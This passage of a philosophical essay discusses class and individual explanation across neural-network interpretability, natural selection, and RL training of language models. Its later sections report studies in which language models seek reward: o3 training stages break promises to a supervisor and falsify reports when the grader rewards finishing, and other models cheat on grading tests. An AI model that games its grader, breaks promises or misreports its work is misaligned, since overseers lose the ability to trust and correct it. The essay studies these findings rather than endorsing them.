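A Pizza network also places *a* and *b* on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them. The direction of this midpoint depends on *a* + *b*, while its distance from the center depends on *a* − *b*. Points on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the center, which has no direction, so the network can't tell what they add up to. Further steps turn the midpoint into the score

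|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The cosine on the right is the Clock's wave. The factor on the left changes its height from pair to pair. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, but the formula also applies to 113. Both 40 + 90 and 67 + 63 equal 17. Suppose a Pizza network used the same five frequencies as Nanda and colleagues' original network. Its waves would have these heights:

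| Frequency | Height for 40 + 90 | Height for 67 + 63 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 35 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| 41 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 42 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 52 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Total score for 17 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

In a Clock network, every height would be 1 and the total would be 5 for both pairs. Using several frequencies therefore has a further benefit in a Pizza network, because some frequencies compensate on pairs where others fail.

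In one of Zhong and colleagues' networks, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on *a* − *b*. When the researchers isolated the contribution of each of this network's three main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. In another network, which was more like the Clock, the score for the correct answer hardly depended on *a* − *b*. The networks differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes. The Pizza-like network gave both inputs constant weight, while the Clock-like network could adjust the weights.

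Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of the adjustable attention between these extremes. Networks with weak attention tended toward the Pizza and networks with strong attention toward the Clock, and the change came at a higher strength in wider networks. Their explanation is that the Clock has to multiply two inputs, which adjustable attention makes easier, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The architecture therefore affects which formula describes a network, even though both kinds of network add perfectly.

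Zhong and colleagues found that only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that solved modular addition placed the numbers on nearly perfect circles. Among those with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 percent. The rest used lines, more complicated curves or other arrangements, though the test for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have had slightly imperfect ones. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites this study among others when it calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but the figures are a good reason not to assume that every network that adds correctly uses circles.

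### Whether the two algorithms are one

McCracken and colleagues defend a version of the view that the Clock and the Pizza are a single mechanism, which Zhong and colleagues described too finely. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

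This doesn't work directly for 113, which has no smaller factors, but waves provide an approximate substitute. At frequency 14, the highest scores for 40 + 90 go to 17 and numbers a few steps of 8 away, such as 1, 9, 25 and 33. At frequency 35, the steps are 42 long, so the highest scores go to 17, 46, 59, 88 and 101. Only 17 is on both lists. McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all narrow down the answer this way.

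Any two networks fit the same description if it is abstract enough, but a description such as "both add correctly" doesn't explain how they add. The one that McCracken and colleagues offer is more informative because it excludes both a memorized table and the schoolbook method of adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is too large. It also leads to a prediction about the number of frequencies. Their theorem implies that, for a modulus of 113, six frequencies chosen at random have at least a 90 percent chance of putting the right answer ahead by more than a tenth of its score. For a modulus of a million, 13 would be enough. In networks trained with many different moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of the modulus.

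This supports a class answer at the coarser level, but the finer difference remains. The heights in the table vary in a Pizza and stay constant in a Clock, so someone who wants to know which sums are hardest for a network needs to know which kind it is.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the bolder claim that networks with adjustable attention don't use the Clock at all. For each frequency, they collected the inputs to all the neurons that carried it and plotted these for every pair of numbers. The Clock should give a circle and the Pizza a filled disc. They took one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues' published examples and found nearly the same disc in both. In hundreds of their own networks, constant and adjustable attention also gave almost indistinguishable results.

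If they are right, the mistake was about the facts, not the level of description. Their evidence about the inputs to the neurons is strong, but it doesn't remove the difference in scores that Zhong and colleagues measured. Two networks can begin with the same disc and differ in how well later steps correct for its weak pairs. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) still treat the Pizza as a separate computation, and report that none of the networks they tested used it.

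Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found an exception to the disc. Networks without attention that received *a* and *b* side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Although a torus has holes and a disc doesn't, the disc is a linear projection of the torus, much like a shadow. They therefore suggest that universality might mean that networks learn either one common shape or projections of it. This seems too permissive because a line and a single point are also projections of a torus, so a useful version would have to limit which projections count.

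Modular multiplication is a better example of a difference that came from the description. Networks trained to multiply seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a different algorithm from the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was an artifact of listing the numbers in their usual order. With a modulus of 7, the numbers from 1 to 6 can all be written as powers of 3, so multiplying them means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the networks use a few frequencies, as they do for addition. The reply succeeds completely here, because the same redescription turns a confusing pattern in the weights into a simple one.

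Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the physical implementation of that algorithm. They hold that a faithful explanation of a network must match its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. This rules out "it adds correctly" as an explanation of how a network adds. The requirement doesn't settle the dispute about the Clock and the Pizza, because descriptions of intermediate steps can also be more or less detailed. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to work at "the right level of resolution", but the right level depends on *F*. Once *F* is fixed, whether two networks share it is a factual question.

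### Recurrent networks

The same problem with choosing a measure arises outside arithmetic. In *Universality and Individuality in Neural Dynamics across Large Populations of Recurrent Networks*, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. The networks used several common architectures and learned three tasks: remembering, producing a wave of a given frequency, and adding up one of two signals while ignoring the other.

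In the memory task, three channels occasionally deliver a positive or negative pulse, and the network has to keep reporting the sign of the latest pulse on each channel, which gives eight possible combinations. The researchers compared the networks' internal activity with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the best linear match between two sets of activity patterns. By this measure, networks with different architectures often differed considerably. The researchers also located each network's fixed points, the internal states that stay the same when no pulse arrives, and traced how the network moves between them. This structure was usually the same across architectures.

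So the architecture changed the geometry of the activity but left its topology, the features that survive stretching and bending, mostly unchanged. The agreement in topology is partly expected, because a network that has to hold eight different memories indefinitely needs at least eight lasting states. The networks also tended to respond alike to small disturbances near their fixed points, which is more informative because the task doesn't obviously require it.

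### What a finer difference can change

Sager and colleagues give a clear example of networks that share an algorithm but differ in important ways. They trained networks to add modulo 31 and varied the learning rule, the method that turns errors into weight changes. Every rule that produced networks able to add new pairs of numbers correctly also produced waves, but the number of neurons carrying the waves varied.

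With a standard rule, the waves were concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. Many of the other neurons barely affected the output because they had received only a weak learning signal while a penalty kept shrinking their weights. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron an equally strong signal, the number rose to about 254. Accuracy on new pairs fell slightly, from 99.8 percent to 97.6.

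The spread-out networks performed better when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly unused. An explanation of why all these networks add with waves can therefore leave out the learning rule, but an explanation of why one of them still works after losing many neurons has to include it.

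Changing the learning rule changed the number of neurons in use, but changing the seed hardly did. In Nanda and colleagues' five runs, changing the seed alone changed the frequencies. So *D* can include the seed but not the learning rule when a class question is about the number of neurons, and it can't include even the seed when the question is about particular frequencies.

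## What an answer about the class tells us about one member

An explanation of why all the members of a class share a behavior sometimes also explains why each member has it, and sometimes doesn't explain this for any of them. In Elliott Sober's example, a school admits only children who pass a reading test. The test explains why all the pupils can read but not why any one of them can, since each would read just as well if the school had rejected them.

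Witteveen's *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (2019) gives the example of Rose, who strongly prefers blue eyes. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but it doesn't explain why her current partner, Thom, has them, because his eyes were blue before they met.

Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that natural selection is like the school's rule. It can explain why the giraffe population consists of long-necked animals, but not why a given giraffe has a long neck rather than a short one. To explain that, a biologist has to describe what the giraffe inherited and how it grew. Philosophers call Sober's position the Negative View. The Positive View is that selection can explain an individual's traits too.

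### Whether selection explains the traits of one animal

The Negative View makes it hard to see what could explain why an individual organism is so well suited to its surroundings. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) illustrates this problem with a chameleon. A biologist could know exactly how the chameleon's sticky tongue and gripping claws developed and still be amazed that a newly hatched one can climb a tree and catch an insect. Development explains the tongue and claws but not why they fit the chameleon's surroundings so well, and on the Negative View, selection can't explain that either.

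Karen Neander objected in 1988, and again in the 1990s, that selection is cumulative. A complex trait such as an eye needs many successive genetic changes, and selection makes the later changes more likely to occur in animals that already have the earlier ones. Suppose that ten animals in a population of a million carry the first change, and that the second occurs in one birth in a million. If the carriers have ten young per generation, the second change will occur in an animal with the first about once in 100,000 generations. If selection has spread the first change to the whole population, this will happen about once a generation. A school that admits only readers is different, because its rule doesn't make any child more likely to learn to read.

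Defenders of the Negative View can accept that selection helps explain why eyes exist. They deny the narrower claim that selection explains why an organism *O* has a trait rather than *that same organism* lacking it, which is how Helgeson (2015) frames the question in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*. Neander's argument may explain why there is an animal with eyes here rather than some other animal without them. Sober would say it doesn't explain why this animal has eyes, because if selection had worked differently for thousands of generations, this animal would never have been born.

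That step depends on what makes an animal in an imagined history the same individual as a real one. Defenders of the Negative View usually rely on origin essentialism, the doctrine that an organism could not have had different parents. Critics such as Mohan Matthen see no reason to bring this doctrine into biology.

Helgeson replies that the critics need their own doctrine about which animal in an imagined history would be this one. In his example, he took the subway to work one day and arrived at 9:00, but would have arrived at 9:30 if he had walked. The person arriving at 9:30 would clearly have been Helgeson, because the walker and the subway passenger would both have been continuous with the man who got up that morning. If he had died in the night, however, it would be absurd to say that his colleague Charlotte, coming in at 9:30, was Helgeson arriving late. In the evolutionary case,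 the real and imagined histories diverge generations before the animal is born, so there is no such continuity to rely on. Anyone who says that this very animal would have lacked eyes therefore has to explain which of the eyeless animals it would have been, and why.

Birch grants Sober the point about parents and attacks another premise. Sober's argument assumes that a factor explains why one thing happened rather than another only if the other would have happened without that factor. Birch imagines being stuck in London on the way to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. He would still be stuck if only one of these problems were fixed, so under Sober's assumption neither explains why he is in London rather than Paris.

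The same problem arises with a dark moth whose parents both had the gene for dark coloring, in a place where pale moths never live long enough to breed. If the parents had carried the gene for pale coloring, this moth would not have existed, so it would not have been pale. Sober's assumption then implies that the parents' genes don't help explain the moth's color, which is absurd.

Birch prefers a procedure he takes from Strevens, which is to work out the most plausible way the alternative could have come about and then identify what would have had to be different. For a particular fish to have lungs rather than gills, its ancestors would have needed a long series of mutations and different surroundings in which the intermediate forms could survive. Selection would therefore have had to be different too, so it is part of the explanation.

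Witteveen thinks that such critics misunderstand what a contrastive question takes for granted. Someone who asks why the moth is dark rather than pale presupposes that the moth exists and is one or the other. Facts that bear only on whether the moth would exist are then irrelevant, while its parents' genes remain relevant. This seems right for the moth but is less convincing for the fish, because it is hard to imagine that same fish with lungs without also imagining very different ancestors.

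The dispute is still open. In *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, Cheng attributes much of it to the two sides trying to explain different things. Supporters of the Positive View want to explain the whole fact that this organism has this trait, while supporters of the Negative View want to explain one contrast within that fact. Cheng considers both aims legitimate but thinks the Negative View is false as a claim about every case. One counterexample is horizontal gene transfer, in which an organism acquires a gene from another that is not its parent. For instance, a bacterium may pick up resistance to a drug from a neighbor because selection has made resistant neighbors common. Without the drug, the same bacterium would probably not have become resistant.

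Witteveen replies to a similar case, in which an animal develops a trait only if enough of its neighbors have it. If selection maintains the number of such neighbors, he counts the explanation as developmental, with selection as one component. Whatever we call the explanation, selection in these cases changes what happens to an organism that is already alive, while the school's rule never changes what happens to a pupil.

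### Explanations by equilibrium

There is much less doubt that selection can explain why one population has about as many males as females. R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics, published the standard argument in 1930. *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* traces the argument back to Darwin and sets out its steps.

Every animal in the next generation has one father and one mother, so the males and the females of this generation have the same number of young in total. If females are scarcer, they average more young than males do. Suppose 60 males and 40 females have 120 young. The males then average two each and the females three. Parents with ten daughters can expect 30 grandchildren, parents with ten sons can expect 20, and parents with six sons and four daughters can expect 24. If the tendency to have daughters is heritable, it will spread, and females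 will become more common.

More generally, if a fraction *m* of the population is male, parents whose young are male with probability *s* can expect a number of grandchildren proportional to

*s*/*m* + (1 − *s*)/(1 − *m*).

This is largest for parents who have only daughters when *m* is more than one half, and for parents who have only sons when *m* is less than one half. When *m* is exactly one half, it equals 2 whatever *s* is, so no tendency has an advantage and the ratio stays where it is. Fisher's full version is about the resources parents put into sons and daughters. If raising a son took twice the resources of raising a daughter, the stable ratio would be one son to two daughters.

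Sober called this kind of reasoning equilibrium explanation in a 1983 paper. A population may have started with too many males or too many females, and any number of accidents may have happened since, but most of these histories lead to the same ratio. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* quotes Sober's remark that one can explain such an outcome "in the face of considerable ignorance of the actual forces and initial conditions". Sober took this as evidence that some explanations of events don't cite their causes. Pendergraft argues that these explanations are causal, on a looser view of what causal information is. On both views, the explanation can leave out the population's actual history.

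How much of a system's history an explanation can leave out depends on the kind of equilibrium. Sober distinguished global equilibria, which a system reaches from any starting point, from local ones, which it reaches only from some. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives a simpler example, a cup of coffee that is at room temperature because it has been standing in an office for hours. Suppose the office is at 20°C and the coffee loses half its excess heat every 20 minutes. After four hours, a cup that started at 90°C and a cup that started at 60°C are both within 0.02 degrees of room temperature, so an explanation can leave out where each started. After only 20 minutes, they are at 55°C and 40°C, and explaining those temperatures requires knowing the starting ones.

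Fisher's argument holds only if parents differ genetically in the mix of sons and daughters they have and mating is roughly random. In some wasps, daughters mate with their brothers before leaving the place where they hatched. A mother needs only a few sons to fertilize all her daughters, so she produces mostly daughters.

The explanations of the classroom and the sex ratio both leave out individual histories, but they work differently, as we can see by changing the factor each one cites. If the school changed its rule, different children would be in the room, but each child would read as before. If sons took more resources to raise, however, the *same population* would move to a different ratio. An answer to a class question therefore explains why a particular member has *F* if the process it cites acted on that member, would have brought it to *F* from any starting point in a range that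 includes the member's own, and has had time to work.

It also matters whether the members are populations or individual animals. Fisher's argument explains the sex ratio in one population of seals, but not why a particular pup is female. A population continues while the animals in it come and go, so it is fairly clear what *that population* would have been like under different selection. The puzzle about identity that is a problem for the Positive View therefore hardly arises for populations.

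### Choosing models and training them

When companies choose which language models to release, they do something like what the school does. Suppose a company trains ten models, gives each a test of honesty and releases the two that pass. Choosing models this way explains why all the company's released models pass the test, but not why either of them does. If the company had used the test scores to train the models, the scores would help explain each model's honesty, because the same network would have behaved differently if trained on different scores. Helgeson's question is easy to answer here, because both versions would be continuous with the weights the network had before training.

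Much of the later training of language models is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers to a task, an automatic grader scores them, and the training procedure makes higher-scoring answers more likely. A class question is why certain traits tend to spread among the answers of any model trained this way.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches this question with the Price equation, which George Price devised to describe natural selection. Let *z* be 1 for an answer that has some trait and 0 for one that lacks it, and let *w* be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of that answer. If the traits of the answers themselves don't change, then

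change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/(average of *w*),

where Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability and negative if they tend to lose it.

Suppose half of the programs a model writes are correct. Correct programs with explanatory comments make up 30 percent of the total, and wrong programs with comments make up 20 percent, so half of all the programs have comments. The grader checks only whether a program is correct and ignores comments. If training multiplies the probability of each correct program by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.8, the share with comments still rises from 50 percent to 52 percent (0.30 × 1.2 + 0.20 × 0.8).

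One experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking* produced this effect in a model that was just a table of probabilities for a fixed set of actions. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. A trait that the reward ignored rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when it was negatively correlated. If no action had the trait, training could not produce it. Further experiments test whether the equation also tracks traits in small language models, where changing the probability of one answer can affect many others.

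The Price equation satisfies the main condition for explaining a single model, since the process it describes acts on each model in training. But applying it requires knowing how the trait and the reward are correlated in that model's own answers, just as applying Euler's formula requires knowing the strut's stiffness. Also, if *w* is defined as the factor by which each probability changed, the equation is true by algebra, whatever caused the changes. Explaining why a trait spread therefore also requires explaining why it was correlated with reward.

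*Physics of RL* suggests why a model might become reward-seeking, meaning that it reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that. A habit suited to one kind of task earns reward only on that kind, whereas working out what the grader will reward can succeed on nearly all tasks. The paper therefore hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In a mathematical toy model, reward-seeking could start out much less probable than task-specific habits and still dominate after training, if the training was varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability required multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

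This resembles a local equilibrium in Sober's sense. Training leads to reward-seeking from only some starting points, and more varied training widens that range. To apply the result to an actual model, we would need to know how probable reward-seeking was before training and how varied the training was, and we would need evidence that large networks behave like the toy model.

### Stages of one training run

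In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research measured reward-seeking in particular models. They define it as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. "Belief" here can simply mean information, true or false, that the model has absorbed and which affects what it does.

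Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a grader usually rewards what the developer wants. As long as it does, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developer behave the same way. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by training copies of a model on invented memos, articles and other documents. In one set of documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer longer loops that do the same job. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If *R* is the share of programs with comprehensions, the difference

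*R*(grader for, users against) − *R*(grader against, users for)

is positive when the model follows the grader more than the users.

The researchers included a rival to the grader because simpler tests had given misleading results. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then given it documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and wrote comprehensions. Such inferences were much less of a problem when two authorities were in conflict. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. In most tests, it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

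Højmark and colleagues then studied four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. For each stage they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little. So the later stages had not simply become more responsive to every authority in the documents.

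In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set described the reverse.

| Stage of the run | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
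|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late stage therefore depended far more on what the documents said about the grader. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave a similar result.

These experiments address why the late version of this model breaks its promise, which is a system question. Part of the answer is that it has absorbed the information that the grader rewards finishing. The experiments also address why the late version differs from the early one. Both come from a single run, so architecture and starting weights can't explain the difference. But other things besides reward-seeking may have increased during the run. For example, later versions might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined several such possibilities and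 found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

The o3 run doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally increases reward-seeking, and the researchers acknowledge that other setups could differ. A correct general theory also wouldn't show why reward-seeking rose in this run. *Physics of RL* could be right that varied tasks favor reward-seeking, even if the o3 run produced it mainly for another reason, such as a grader that was easy to predict. To test whether the theory explains the run, someone would have to repeat the run with more and less varied tasks and see whether the rise in reward-seeking changed as the theory predicts.

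### Agreement and difference between models

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence of reward-seeking in models from more than one developer. In early stages of training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check. Even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading, a monitor of its internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of the training episodes sampled. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. The two o3 stages that Højmark and colleagues tested took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of cases on tasks designed to reveal this.

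This is good evidence that reward-seeking isn't limited to one company's models. It is weaker evidence that the models share one behavior *F*, because speculating about a grader, showing internal signs of awareness and cheating on a test are different behaviors. A model can also cheat out of a narrow habit, without tracking what the grader wants. The percentages come from different kinds of tasks, so we can't conclude that o3 is eight times as prone to reward-seeking as Opus.

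Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase in future models, partly because developers are using more reinforcement learning and partly because models are getting better at recognizing their situation. This expectation is reasonable, and it rests more on the proposed cause and the rise within the o3 run than on the agreement between different companies' models, which many other causes could also produce.

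The agreement also can't explain why some models show the behavior more than others. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and both models had learned to cheat on the tests that graded their programs. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model followed the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops before and after this training.

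| Model | Average shift toward the grader, original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

A plausible explanation for the rise in both numbers is that both models had received reward for cheating. But that reward can't fully explain why the first number rose by 53 points and the second by only 13, because both models received it. Sober makes the same point about dessert, in a passage that Birch quotes. Sober's sweet tooth explains why the waiter brings him a dessert, but not why it is cake rather than ice cream.

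An answer about the class can tell us more about one member if it contains a quantity that varies between members. Euler's formula explains both why struts buckle and, once somebody has measured their stiffness, why the steel rod carries twenty times the load of the pine one. Nobody has identified such a quantity for the two language models. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had taken in the training more thoroughly, but this largely restates the difference. The documents may also have mattered, because they described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues warn against comparing the two model families directly.

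We can't tell these explanations apart with only two models, because the models also differ in architecture, training text and much else. A better experiment would give several models the same reinforcement learning and use documents that name each model's own developer. If the difference disappeared when the documents changed, the names were probably responsible. If it remained, the researchers could vary the amount of training, or start from versions of one model that differ in a single respect. For the same reason, a survey in which most models share a behavior can't by itself explain the exceptions. Explaining them requires comparing them with the rest and finding a difference that changes the behavior when it alone is varied.

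### What to expect of a deployed model

Suppose that researchers have tested twelve language models and all twelve show some behavior, and that a company then releases a thirteenth. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that the new model shows it too. After *n* successes in *n* trials, the chance of another is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

which is 13/14, or 93 percent, for twelve models. Højmark and colleagues use the same rule to keep their own rates away from exactly 0 and 100 percent.

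The rule assumes that before testing, the thirteenth model is no different from the other twelve in any way that bears on the behavior, and that each of the twelve provides separate evidence. But language models often share training text or descend from one another. If the twelve belong to three families whose members always agree, they provide only three separate pieces of evidence, and the estimate falls to 4/5, or 80 percent. If the new model was trained differently, the rule may not apply.

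Knowing why the twelve models agree lets us predict another model's behavior better than counting them does. If the reason is a process that acts on each model in training, we can expect the same behavior from any new model that goes through that process from a suitable starting point. If the reason is that companies release only models that pass a certain test, we can expect it from any released model that had to pass the same test. But in this second case we can infer little about how the model will behave where the test doesn't apply, because a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers want may both pass, and they may behave differently once no grader is present.

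Finding out which kind of model one has requires experiments on that model, and even these support conclusions about only a limited set of situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of tasks, because a model may reason about graders when it writes programs but not in ordinary conversation. In the o3 run, the rise was large for short programming problems and for the tasks with a promise, but smaller and less certain for two other kinds of task, and the researchers don't know why. "Why does this model follow the grader?" is therefore also a question about a class, in this case one model's behavior over many tasks, and a good answer to it can fail for some of those tasks.

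The version of the model matters too, because the o3 stages in the study came from a run meant to improve the model's abilities and had no safety training. The 87 percent is a reason to test whether the o3 that OpenAI released would break its promise under the same conditions, but it is not an estimate of the result.
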